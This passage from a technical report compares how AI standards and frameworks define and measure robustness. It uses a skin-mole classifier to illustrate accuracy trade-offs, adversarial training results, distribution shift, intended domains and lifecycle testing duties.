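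### The placements compared

The table adds ISO/IEC 25059 for comparison.

| Framework | Parent category | Definition or description | Measure attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Reliability | Maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances" | None in the draft measurement standard, 25023 |
| Catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues | Reliability | Correct answers on disturbed inputs, up to a boundary | A target interval for each disturbance, with values that the developer sets |
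| ISO/IEC outline on reliability assessment | None, as reliability assessment excludes robustness | None | Only for reliability, as the chance of running without failure |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable, beside accuracy | Maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" | None, with metrics and thresholds left to human judgement |
| AIST guideline | Quality of machine learning models, beside correctness | "Stability": expected behaviour on inputs outside the developer's data | Requirements graded by level |
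| DIN SPEC 92001 | None, as robustness is a top-level pillar | Withstanding both optimised and natural disturbances | An evaluation step for each of the two kinds |

None of these frameworks sets a passing threshold for robustness. The catalog comes closest to a measurable requirement, since it requires the developer to choose a metric and a target for each disturbance before testing.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, count at least 74 ways of classifying AI risks and argue that regulators can't readily compare the results of audits that use different ones. They work for an audit firm that has its own classification to promote, but a single failure of the skin classifier illustrates the problem.

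### Where a new phone camera would go

Suppose a manufacturer releases a phone whose camera software smooths skin. The classifier's accuracy remains 94% on photographs from older phones but is 85% on those from the new one. Under ISO/IEC 25059, this is a loss of robustness because the new photographs are unseen inputs. DIN SPEC 92001-2 leads to nearly the same answer, since it lists dataset shift (a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use) among the terms for corruption robustness. Adversarial robustness doesn't apply because the smoothing wasn't intended to deceive the classifier.

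Under the NIST framework, the failure is one of robustness and perhaps also of accuracy. If patients can be expected to buy new phones, a test set with only old phones no longer represents expected use, and the supplier's figure of 94% is out of date. The supplier then has to correct its accuracy claim as well as explain a weakness in robustness.

AIST's heading for upkeep in operation fits the case almost word for word, since it includes adapting to changes in "the system feeding input to the AI", which here is the phone. If the developer had tried the new camera before launch, the same drop would have counted against stability. The heading therefore depends on when the problem is found, and so does who has to act on it. Whoever trains the model handles problems found before launch, and whoever monitors it handles those found later.

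The Fraunhofer catalog offers the most possible headings. A phone that appears after the system's launch belongs first under control of dynamics, much like the catalog's example of a face recognition system trained before the pandemic that then had to deal with masks. That heading requires regular reviews at intervals that match the speed of change. For phones, the minimum would probably be a yearly review.

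Once a review has found the drop, the boundary determines what the developer has to do. If the specification covers mild smoothing, the classifier should have handled the photographs, and the drop is a robustness failure. If the specification covers only a list of tested phones, the classifier should have rejected the photographs, and the drop is an interception failure. If the developer decides that photographs from the new phone are now regular inputs, they become standard cases, which the training and test data have to cover.

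Under the outline for reliability assessment, there may be no failure to record, because the service runs and every photograph gets an answer. In one of the outline's sample cases, a system relies on another company's language model and breaks when an update changes the output format. This counts as a reliability failure. By analogy, the new phone would cause one if it saved its pictures in a format that the classifier couldn't open. Wrong answers caused by smoother skin in the pictures would count only if the clinic had chosen to log wrong answers as failures.

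A supplier who has to report under several frameworks can avoid much of this sorting by first recording the phone model, its release date, the number of photographs and the accuracy on old and new phones. Each report can then present the same drop from 94% to 85% under its own heading. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly link a single risk of leaking personal data, with its measured leak rates, to seven outside frameworks.

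## Telling robustness apart from accuracy

The skin classifier's 94% in ordinary conditions measures its functional correctness, and its drop to 85% on a new phone is a loss of robustness. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the planned standard on statistical methods, associates performance with typical conditions, and robustness with how performance changes under "alternate, extreme, or any other unexpected or unwanted conditions".

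Robustness is a change in the level of accuracy, so finding it takes two measurements. Wang and colleagues cite research on software testing that defines correctness as the probability that a system "gets things right", and robustness as the difference in correctness with and without a perturbation.

### Robustness tests and subgroup analysis

Developers often compare a system's scores on different parts of its ordinary data, for example on moles with and without hair growing across them. In the 24029-3 draft, ISO/IEC classes this as performance analysis, which helps developers understand and improve a system. Robustness assessment examines how the system responds to an undesirable feature or condition. According to the draft, both can involve comparing two scores, but they differ in their objective.

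Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ordinary photographs show hair, and the classifier is right on 90% of those and 95% of the other 800, or 94% overall. A developer who wants to know where more training data would help would treat the five-point difference as a subgroup result, while one who regards hair as an unwanted condition would treat it as a loss of robustness. The photographs and the arithmetic are the same either way, so a buyer who sees only the results can't tell which assessment it was.

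An example in the same draft makes robustness even harder to separate from accuracy. ISO/IEC describes a German speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If its performance differs as a result, ISO/IEC counts this as a robustness concern, although the individual voices are no more unusual than before and only the proportions have changed. Likewise, if half of the skin photographs showed hair instead of a fifth, the classifier's accuracy would be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 90 = 92.5%. The drop of 1.5 points is the gap between the subgroups (5 points) multiplied by the change in the share of hairy photographs (0.3). As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, anyone with the subgroup figures can calculate the robustness figure without another test.

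Some researchers measure robustness by subgroup scores. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), which proposes a training method, uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group the classifier handles worst. Each group combines a correct answer with an irrelevant attribute that tends to appear with certain answers in the training data. For example, if most of the suspicious moles in the training photographs lay beside a ruler, a classifier could learn to look for rulers. The four groups would then be suspicious and harmless moles, each with and without a ruler. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so changing the proportions of the groups cannot lower it below the worst-group accuracy. In the hair example, that minimum is 90%, even if every photograph shows hair.

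So robustness and accuracy are not separate kinds of measurement. Distinguishing them is still useful when writing requirements, because a robustness requirement usually allows some loss of accuracy. A buyer might accept a loss of five points for hair, since the clinic can ask the patient to brush it aside and take another picture. The same allowance would be hard to justify for dark skin, which is not a disturbed version of light skin. Accuracy for each skin tone belongs with the ordinary accuracy requirements, and the same minimum should apply to all skin tones.

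A tester can also separate robustness from accuracy by photographing each mole twice, once in daylight and once under a lamp. The 24029-3 draft calls such matched examples minimal pairs. Paired photographs show the same mole, whereas subgroups consist of different moles, so a gap between subgroups may just mean that one contains harder cases. ISO/IEC also allows testers to use two datasets from different sources, provided that their main difference is the one under test, but a gap between those datasets may likewise mean that one contains harder cases.

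### Three measures and two models

There are three common ways to put a number on robustness:

- The absolute drop is ordinary accuracy minus accuracy under perturbation, in percentage points.
- The ratio is accuracy under perturbation divided by ordinary accuracy.
- Accuracy under perturbation is the share of right answers in the changed conditions, with no comparison.

They can favour different systems. Suppose a clinic has to choose between two versions of the skin classifier and tests both in poor light:

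| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94% | 86% |
| Accuracy in poor light | 88% | 84% |
| Absolute drop | 6 points | 2 points |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 photographs in poor light | 120 | 160 |

Under the performance-drop method in the 24029-3 draft, a smaller drop means a more robust system, and a system counts as robust if its drop is below a threshold that someone has set beforehand. With a threshold of five points, B passes and A fails. Yet A is right more often in both conditions. If a share s of the clinic's photographs comes from poorly lit rooms, A's overall accuracy is 94 − 6s and B's is 86 − 2s. A leads by 8 − 4s, which is never less than four points. (This leaves aside sampling error, which on a small test set could easily account for a difference of that size.)

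B's smaller drop could matter if the light gets dimmer than it was in the test. Suppose each further step of dimming lowers A's accuracy by another six percentage points and B's by another two. Two steps below daylight, both models are right on 82% of photographs, and at three steps B leads by 80% to 76%. The drop can therefore be a useful warning about untested conditions, but that depends on accuracy continuing to fall at the same rate, which can be checked only by testing in dimmer light.

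Some tests of AI agents use the ratio, which usually ranks systems in the same order as the drop, but not always. A fall from 94% to 88.5% is a bigger drop than a fall from 70% to 65%, but it leaves a higher ratio (0.94 against 0.93) because the ratio measures the loss relative to the starting accuracy. The ratio can also make a bad result look moderate. If half of all photographs need a referral, tossing a coin gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that falls from 94% to 50% then does no better than a coin toss, but its ratio is still 0.53.

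The drop and the ratio are also net figures. If, out of 1,000 answers, lamplight makes 60 right ones wrong and 60 wrong ones right, accuracy stays at 94% and the drop is zero, although 120 patients would get different advice depending on the lamp. Stability, measured as the share of answers that don't change, would be only 88%.

### A classifier that always answers "refer"

The easiest way for a program to avoid a drop in accuracy is to ignore the photograph. Suppose 30% of the moles need a referral, in good light and in bad. A program that always answers "refer" is right 30% of the time in both, so its drop in accuracy is 0, the ratio of its two accuracies is 1, and its answers never change. If 40% of the moles photographed in the evening needed a referral, its accuracy would appear to improve in evening light.

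*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" at an input if its answer stays the same under every small change up to a given size, and "astute" if that answer is also correct. The program that always refers is robust on every photograph and astute on 30% of them. Yang and colleagues make astuteness the goal, in effect choosing accuracy under perturbation over stability.

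*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) adds that when a classifier is right less than half the time, making it more robust lowers its accuracy under perturbation. With two possible answers, an answer under perturbation is right if it was right before and stayed the same, or if it was wrong before and flipped. If a share A of the answers was right before, a share S stays the same, and flips are equally common among right and wrong answers, accuracy under perturbation is A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S). For the program that always refers patients, A is 0.3 and S is 1, which gives 0.30. If a tenth of its answers flipped at random, accuracy would rise to 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

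Measuring accuracy under perturbation exposes this program, but that measure isn't safe on its own either. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a constant answer scores better under attack than a perfect classifier. The example divides a line into narrow strips whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on undisturbed points. But an attacker who can move any point by the width of a strip can always push it into the next one, so the perfect classifier's accuracy under attack is zero. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" is right half the time with or without the attack, so it has both the smaller drop in accuracy and the higher accuracy under perturbation.

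The attack in this example is arguably too strong, because it moves every point to a place where a different answer would normally be correct. A buyer can make the same mistake by requiring robustness to blur so heavy that a suspicious mole looks exactly like a harmless one.

### Which requirements to pair

A robustness requirement therefore needs a minimum for ordinary accuracy beside it. What to pair with that minimum is less obvious.

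One option is to require at least 90% accuracy in daylight and a drop of no more than five points in poor light. The program that always refers now fails, and any system that passes is right on at least 85% of photographs in poor light. But model A also fails, despite being right on 88% of photographs in poor light, because its accuracy in daylight is more than five points higher. Its supplier could make it pass by reducing its daylight accuracy to 93%, without improving it in poor light. Requiring a minimum ratio of poor-light accuracy to daylight accuracy has the same fault.

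It is better to require two minimum scores, for example 90% in ordinary conditions and 85% in poor light. System A passes, while system B and the program that always refers both fail. No supplier gains by lowering a score. A buyer who has to use the drop method in the 24029-3 draft can also require both minimums and allow a drop large enough for a system like A to pass.

A useless system can still meet both minimums if one answer is correct much more often than the other. If only 5% of moles need a referral, a program that never refers anyone is right 95% of the time in any light, but it misses every suspicious mole. The buyer should therefore set separate minimums, in each condition, for the share of suspicious moles that the classifier refers and the share of harmless ones that it doesn't. A program that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one of these measures and 0% on the other.

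### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Minimums for both accuracy and robustness are reasonable only if some classifier can meet both, and the trade-off that ISO/IEC 25059 mentions might prevent that. Most research on this question concerns adversarial examples, where the perturbation is the worst one an attacker can find within a size limit.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the altered images. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training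 raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%. When the attacker was limited to 2 steps, adversarial training produced a network with 69.9% accuracy under attack and 89.6% on unaltered images.

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy much less on an easier task, recognizing the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Training against the mildest attack raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% without lowering ordinary accuracy. With few training examples, it even improved ordinary accuracy, because the altered images worked as extra data.

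Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data. In their example, each input has one strong clue, which points to the correct answer 95% of the time, and many faint clues, each barely better than a coin toss. Averaging the faint clues gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly so that together they point to the wrong answer. A classifier's accuracy under attack can then be at most 19 times its ordinary error rate, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% for one with 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

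The factor of 19 is 95 divided by 5. In the 5% of ordinary cases where the strong clue is wrong, a classifier must follow the faint clues to be right. Under attack, the strong clue and the faint clues disagree in the other 95% of cases, where following the faint clues gives the wrong answer. So a classifier that gains accuracy on the 5% by following the faint clues loses 19 times as much under attack.

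Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into something a developer can adjust. They split the error rate under attack into ordinary error and "boundary error", which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to its dividing line that an attacker can push them across. Boundary error is the absolute drop under another name. Their training method has a weight that sets how much reducing it matters. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

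| Weight on robustness | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 points |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9 points |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 points |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 points |

Early gains in robustness sacrifice less ordinary accuracy per point than later ones. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy under attack by 11 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than two. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.2. A supplier who reports only the drop from ordinary accuracy to accuracy under attack would have a reason to choose the highest weight, even though the last increase barely improves accuracy under attack.

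Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the trade-off is not inherent. They measured the distance between images of different categories in four standard collections. If the nearest two images from different categories are more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move an image, no attack can bring an image closer to a wrong category than to its own. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images from different categories was 0.212, while the usual attack moves an image by 0.031 on the same scale. The other collections also met this condition after Yang and colleagues removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. They then proved that, for data separated in this way, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest category is always right, with or without the attack.

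Wang and colleagues read this work as disproving that the trade-off is inevitable. That seems right for clean collections of images, but the proof shows only that a classifier without the trade-off exists. To build one, a developer would need to know which images belong to each category, including images nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods of the time did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both kinds of accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods then in use.

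The two proofs don't contradict each other, because they are about different data. The categories overlap in the example with faint clues but not in the four image collections. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given collection and that networks might still learn fragile clues instead. For the skin classifier, suspicious and harmless moles are probably less distinct in photographs than cats and lorries are, since doctors often need a biopsy to be sure. A buyer should therefore expect some trade-off to remain even with better training.

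More recent work attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, such as the ruler beside the mole. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that a model can raise its accuracy on a fixed set of conditions by using any correlation that helps, including those that break when conditions change. Discouraging a network from using shortcuts makes it more robust but often lowers its ordinary accuracy. The paper proposes relying on features that cause the correct answer, because these remain predictive in new conditions. The shortcut explanation accounts for the trade-off quite well, but it also suggests that part of the lost accuracy was of little use. If a classifier scores 94% partly by spotting rulers, it will lose the points it gains from them at any clinic that doesn't use rulers.

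### Accuracy on the line

Most clinics encounter natural changes, such as new phones and poor lighting, far more often than attackers. Early research on these changes was more encouraging, finding that the more accurate model usually also performs better when conditions change.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. The classifiers sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One condition was a newer test set, collected by repeating the original procedure. Every model scored lower on it than on the original test set, but a model's score on the original predicted its score on the new one almost perfectly.

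Taori and colleagues used this pattern to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, which is much like A and B, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the new images. Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy in the new conditions minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary score. They estimate the expected accuracy from a curve fitted to 78 models that had no special robustness training.

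Suppose such a curve existed for skin classifiers, and that models with 94% ordinary accuracy typically scored 89% in poor light, while those with 86% typically scored 77%. Model A would have an effective robustness of 88 − 89 = −1 point, and B of 84 − 77 = +7 points. B's developers have evidently done something other developers could learn from, but a clinic choosing between the two should still take A because it is more accurate both in ordinary conditions and in poor light.

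Taori and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a second measure, relative robustness, which is the accuracy of a specially trained model in the new conditions minus that of the same model without the special training. The two measures can have opposite signs. One test used short video clips and counted a model as right only if it got all of several neighbouring frames right. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test. But the average relative robustness, for models built on one common network design, was −8.5 points, so the special training had reduced their accuracy. Across all the tests, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural changes, and it didn't always work. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often didn't carry over to natural ones.

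A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each in ordinary and changed conditions, and plotted the two scores against each other on a nonlinear scale. The table gives R² for some of their comparisons; an R² of 1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a straight line.

| Change in conditions | Number of models | R² |
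|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Where the line holds, a buyer who has only the ordinary scores can still pick the model that will do best in the new conditions. The models' losses were predictable, but nearly all of them lost accuracy, so the line doesn't mean that they are robust.

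The exception most relevant to the skin classifier comes from breast cancer detection. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer that had spread, using images of tissue samples, and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were right on 95% of images from the hospitals that had supplied training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation. A supplier's figure of 95% would therefore have been almost useless for predicting a model's accuracy at the new hospital.

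Later work has made the line look less dependable. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse in new conditions. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line often results from the choice of tests. If rulers also appear beside suspicious moles at the new clinic, a classifier that relies on rulers will do well at both clinics, and its scores will lie on the line. Exposing that reliance would require testing it where rulers don't accompany suspicious moles.

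The linear relation between models' accuracy in their original setting and in a new one can also be an effect of pooling examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of examples in widely used test sets for which this relation does not hold. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples in the new setting that the models with the best scores in the original setting got wrong, excluding examples that were simply hard to classify.

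The same thing could happen with models A and B. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs taken in poor light show dark skin. A could score 88% overall by getting 95% right on light skin and 60% on dark skin, while B scores 84% by getting 85% right on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A clinic that compared only the totals would choose A, and its patients with dark skin would get twice as many wrong answers as with B. The minimum for poor light therefore has to apply to each group of patients separately, and checking that requires the kind of subgroup analysis that the 24029-3 draft distinguishes from robustness assessment.

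## Writing down the conditions and the behaviour required

If a requirement sets a minimum of 85% accuracy "in poor light", a tester has to guess how dim the light should be, whether the photograph may also be blurred, and what the classifier should do if it can't make out the mole. Clauses 5 and 6 of the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 offer a way to settle such questions in advance. They repeat the phrase "under any circumstances" as a general goal, but have developers document a finite set of conditions. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026 but has not yet published it as a standard, so details can still change.

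### Describing the intended domain

The intended domain is the range of inputs and conditions that a developer designs a system to handle. In 24029-2, the standard on formal methods, ISO (2023) describes a domain by its attributes, which are properties that a person or a program can tell apart. For example, in a system that captures faces, a face has to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of it to be visible. Attributes can also be categories, such as the words in a sentence.

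An attribute is useful only if someone can check it, as with "a mole at least 200 pixels across" but not "photographs of reasonable quality". Some attributes are easy to check but have side effects. A minimum average brightness for the picture would reject more photographs of dark skin than of light skin taken in the same room. Specifying the room's light level in lux avoids this problem, and a program can estimate it roughly from the exposure settings that phones store with each picture.

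### Listing the perturbations

ISO/IEC describes two ways to find perturbations. The top-down approach starts from the domain and breaks it into parts, such as the weather, lighting and road conditions a self-driving car will meet. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) does this for a vision system and identifies sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes. The bottom-up approach starts from failures in the field. A clinic that reviews its system's wrong answers might find that many came from photographs taken in a bathroom mirror, which nobody had considered during design. ISO/IEC recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when there are no field failures to study.

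A checklist can make the top-down approach more systematic. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used one with 1,470 entries on what can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 that applied to changes in a single image. Forty-five of 50 ready-made image transformations matched an entry. They then dropped those that couldn't vary continuously and kept one per entry, which left eight, including blur, frost and noise. A short list produced this way therefore reflects practical choices as well as hazards.

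Developers should also write down what they leave out. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* requires a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application to approve any justification for omitting robustness to attacks.

Listing "blur" as a condition means little unless the list also gives its strength. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions, and then blurred the test images to different degrees. The table shows how much the strength of the blur affected the results for one network, which was set to catch 84% of melanomas at every level of blur.

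| Blur, in pixels | Other lesions correctly cleared |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 1.00 | 83% |
| 2.17 | 74% |
| 3.33 | 54% |
| 4.50 | 35% |

(They measured blur by the width of the smoothing curve, so these figures aren't comparable with the six-pixel boundary used earlier for the skin classifier, which concerns the spread of a sharp edge.)

Petrie and colleagues considered a loss too large if it exceeded the gap between an expert and an average dermatologist. By this test, the acceptable range ends somewhere between 1.00 and 2.17 pixels, and they recommend that classifiers reject images outside it. They call the numbers preliminary. A bigger problem for a buyer is that this method sets the conditions according to how the classifier performs, so a weaker product would get an easier test.

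Hu and colleagues base the range on human performance instead. About 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in altered images, and the range ends where their performance begins to decline. For frost, this limit was 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality. The limit doesn't depend on any product, but for moles the participants would have to be dermatologists, who are harder to recruit in such large numbers. Neither method shows how often a condition occurs. Petrie and colleagues were also working on that, by measuring flaws in more than 8,000 smartphone photographs of moles. For a clinic, the best starting point is probably the photographs its own patients send in.

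ISO/IEC requires each perturbation to be tested separately, where possible, and in "meaningful combinations". *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for car cameras that gives each fault two or three states, such as no, light or heavy scratching of the lens, and notes which faults go together. Six faults that arise from use would give 144 combinations, which these dependencies reduce to 108. Four other groups of faults have between 12 and 72 combinations each. Crossing all five groups would give about 81 million, far too many to test, and the paper leaves the choice of the most critical ones to future work. The earlier grid for the skin classifier has 12 cells for blur and lighting. Adding three groups of skin tone and the presence or absence of hair gives a more manageable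 72 combinations.

### In-domain or out-of-domain

ISO/IEC requires developers to document which of two kinds of robustness they are assessing. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions inside the intended domain. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs, or mixes of inputs, that lie outside it. The draft's examples concern the speech recogniser mentioned earlier, whose domain is German as people speak it in Germany:

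| Condition | Kind of robustness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distant voices, a poor microphone or a corrupted audio file | In-domain | Such noise can occur in normal use |
| Technical terms borrowed from English | In-domain | The words are unusual but belong to German |
| Austrian German | Out-of-domain | Its words and pronunciation differ from those the recogniser is for |
| 80% male speakers instead of 50% | Out-of-domain | Each voice fits the domain, but the mix does not |

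Testing the recogniser on Austrian German gives users an idea of what will happen if they use it in Austria, without committing the developer to supporting it there. A tester can choose Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or cover every form of German from outside Germany.

The draft is inconsistent about the boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain conditions. Its list of abbreviations expands "OOD" as "out-of-distribution", but clause 6 uses it for conditions outside the intended domain. ISO/IEC discusses distribution shift, a statistical difference between the training data and the data in use, under in-domain robustness. Yet the changed mix of speakers, also a statistical difference, appears as an out-of-domain example. A later clause measures the performance drop between "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" data, although its examples include noise that could easily occur inside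 the domain.

Much of this confusion comes from treating the boundary of the domain, which the developer chooses and writes down, as the boundary of the training distribution, which is a fact about the data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the two in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that hardly appears in the training images is inside the domain but outside the training distribution. By contrast, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts any difference between the training and test distributions as out-of-distribution, without reference to the system's purpose.

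If a skin classifier's specification includes lamplight and covers only adults, a lamplit photograph of an adult's mole is in-domain even if the training set contains no lamplit photographs, and a child's mole is out-of-domain even if the training set contains many. Requirements should refer to the domain because a buyer can read the specification but rarely sees the training data.

A change in the mix of cases should be listed as a separate condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it subpopulation shift, and it often occurs with other changes. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images from dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its score, an average over four diagnoses that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from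 74.3% to 54.9%. The mix of diagnoses also differed: the most common skin cancer in the smartphone set made up 61% of those photographs but only 5% of the original images. With equal numbers of each diagnosis in both sets, the gap shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8. About a quarter of the loss therefore came from the mix, and the rest from the cameras and other differences between the two collections.

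### The behaviour required

"Maintaining performance" can mean that the output stays the same, that it changes within limits, or that a person takes over. ISO/IEC lists four behaviours that a developer can specify, and separately allows for detection and hand-over:

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example for the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same under a specified perturbation | The decision doesn't change when the patient turns the phone sideways |
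| Sensitivity | The output may vary, but only within set limits | The estimated risk moves by no more than five points when the light dims slightly |
| Relevance | The appropriate parts of the input determine the output | The mole has more influence than a ruler beside it |
| Reachability | A system that acts step by step reaches certain states, or never reaches them | An app that guides patients never asks for a fourth photograph without offering an appointment |
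| Detection and hand-over | The system recognises a condition and a person takes over | A nurse receives the pictures that the classifier can't read |

Stability suits classifiers, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 recommends it for any decision by a neural network. A developer can write a requirement by asking whether the answer stays the same with up to six pixels of blur. Asking how much blur it takes to change the answer is more useful for comparing products.

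Even modest stability requirements can be hard to meet. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that matched dermatologists at recognising melanoma. A representative network gave inconsistent answers for 24 of 79 lesions when shown several photographs of the same lesion from the same setting. Rotating or flipping an image, or adjusting its brightness or contrast, changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions.

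A stable answer can still be wrong, so Hu and colleagues write separate requirements for keeping answers correct and for keeping them the same. Testers need to know the right answers only when checking correctness. The correctness requirement allows no loss of accuracy within the range of conditions that people tolerate, which is stricter than setting a lower minimum for difficult conditions.

In the 2022 draft of 24029-2, ISO (2022) described sensitivity as responding to a change in the input when that change is informative. But according to a note in the published edition, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the changes are informative, which is the opposite and probably an editing mistake. It is therefore safer to spell out the required behaviour than to rely on the word "sensitivity". For example, the estimated risk must rise when a mole's edge becomes more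 irregular, but must barely change when the light dims.

A relevance requirement would have caught a problem Petrie and colleagues had. Several thousand of their images of harmless moles showed large coloured marking disks, and their early networks learned to detect the disks. The team cropped the images to remove such clues where possible. Relevance is harder to score than stability because experts can disagree about which parts of an image ought to matter. ISO suggests agreeing beforehand on how to resolve these disagreements, for example by a vote. ISO/IEC 24029-3 also cautions that an explanation for one input may not hold for others.

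Reachability, meaning which states a system can enter, matters when the system's outputs affect its next inputs. In ISO/IEC's example, a system that steers aircraft away from each other must never reach a state in which they collide. Testing can miss rare sequences that lead to failure, so ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods for checking reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough.

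When a system must hand unfamiliar inputs over to a person, its robustness depends on how well it detects them. Young and colleagues tested one network on images of two skin conditions that were absent from its training data. The network classified them as melanoma about as confidently as it did real melanomas. If it had been required to refer images to a doctor only when its confidence was low, it would have failed to refer many of these.

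### Duties over the system's life

ISO/IEC spreads the work over the stages of a system's life. "Must" in the table stands for the draft's "shall".

| Stage | What the developer or operator does |
|---|---|
| Inception | Must document the robustness objectives and measures, and should describe the type, variability and strength of each perturbation |
| Design and development | Must describe the data, and must set thresholds for any newly found risks |
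| Verification and validation | Must compare the results in each part of the domain with the threshold for that part |
| Deployment | Should check that new hardware or software doesn't push results past the thresholds |
| Operation | Must regularly collect representative data and test it against the same thresholds |
| Continuous learning | Must test the updated network on both the new and the previous data, and keep the results |
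| Re-evaluation | Must repeat the original tests and document how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | Should make a final assessment, which can help in designing a successor |

Thresholds should be set at inception, but under the draft, a developer who sets none at that stage must set one during development, taking into account how well the system performs. A supplier could therefore measure 83% in lamplight and then set the threshold at 82%. A buyer can prevent this by putting the thresholds in the contract.

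The check at deployment matters because a network that runs on a phone often uses less precise numbers than the one its developers tested, to save memory and time. If the classifier refers every mole with a risk score of at least 0.500, rounding that turns 0.501 into 0.498 changes the decision. The order of additions can also affect the result, since computers round after each step. ISO/IEC therefore requires any such assessment to consider the reordering of calculations as well as the precision of each operation.

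In operation, it is hard to find out which answers were right. Doctors see the patients whom the classifier refers, so they discover the false alarms, but they do not see the patients whose melanoma it missed. Unless a doctor also checks a random sample of the "no referral" photographs, the clinic could test every month and never learn that the classifier misses more suspicious moles than before.

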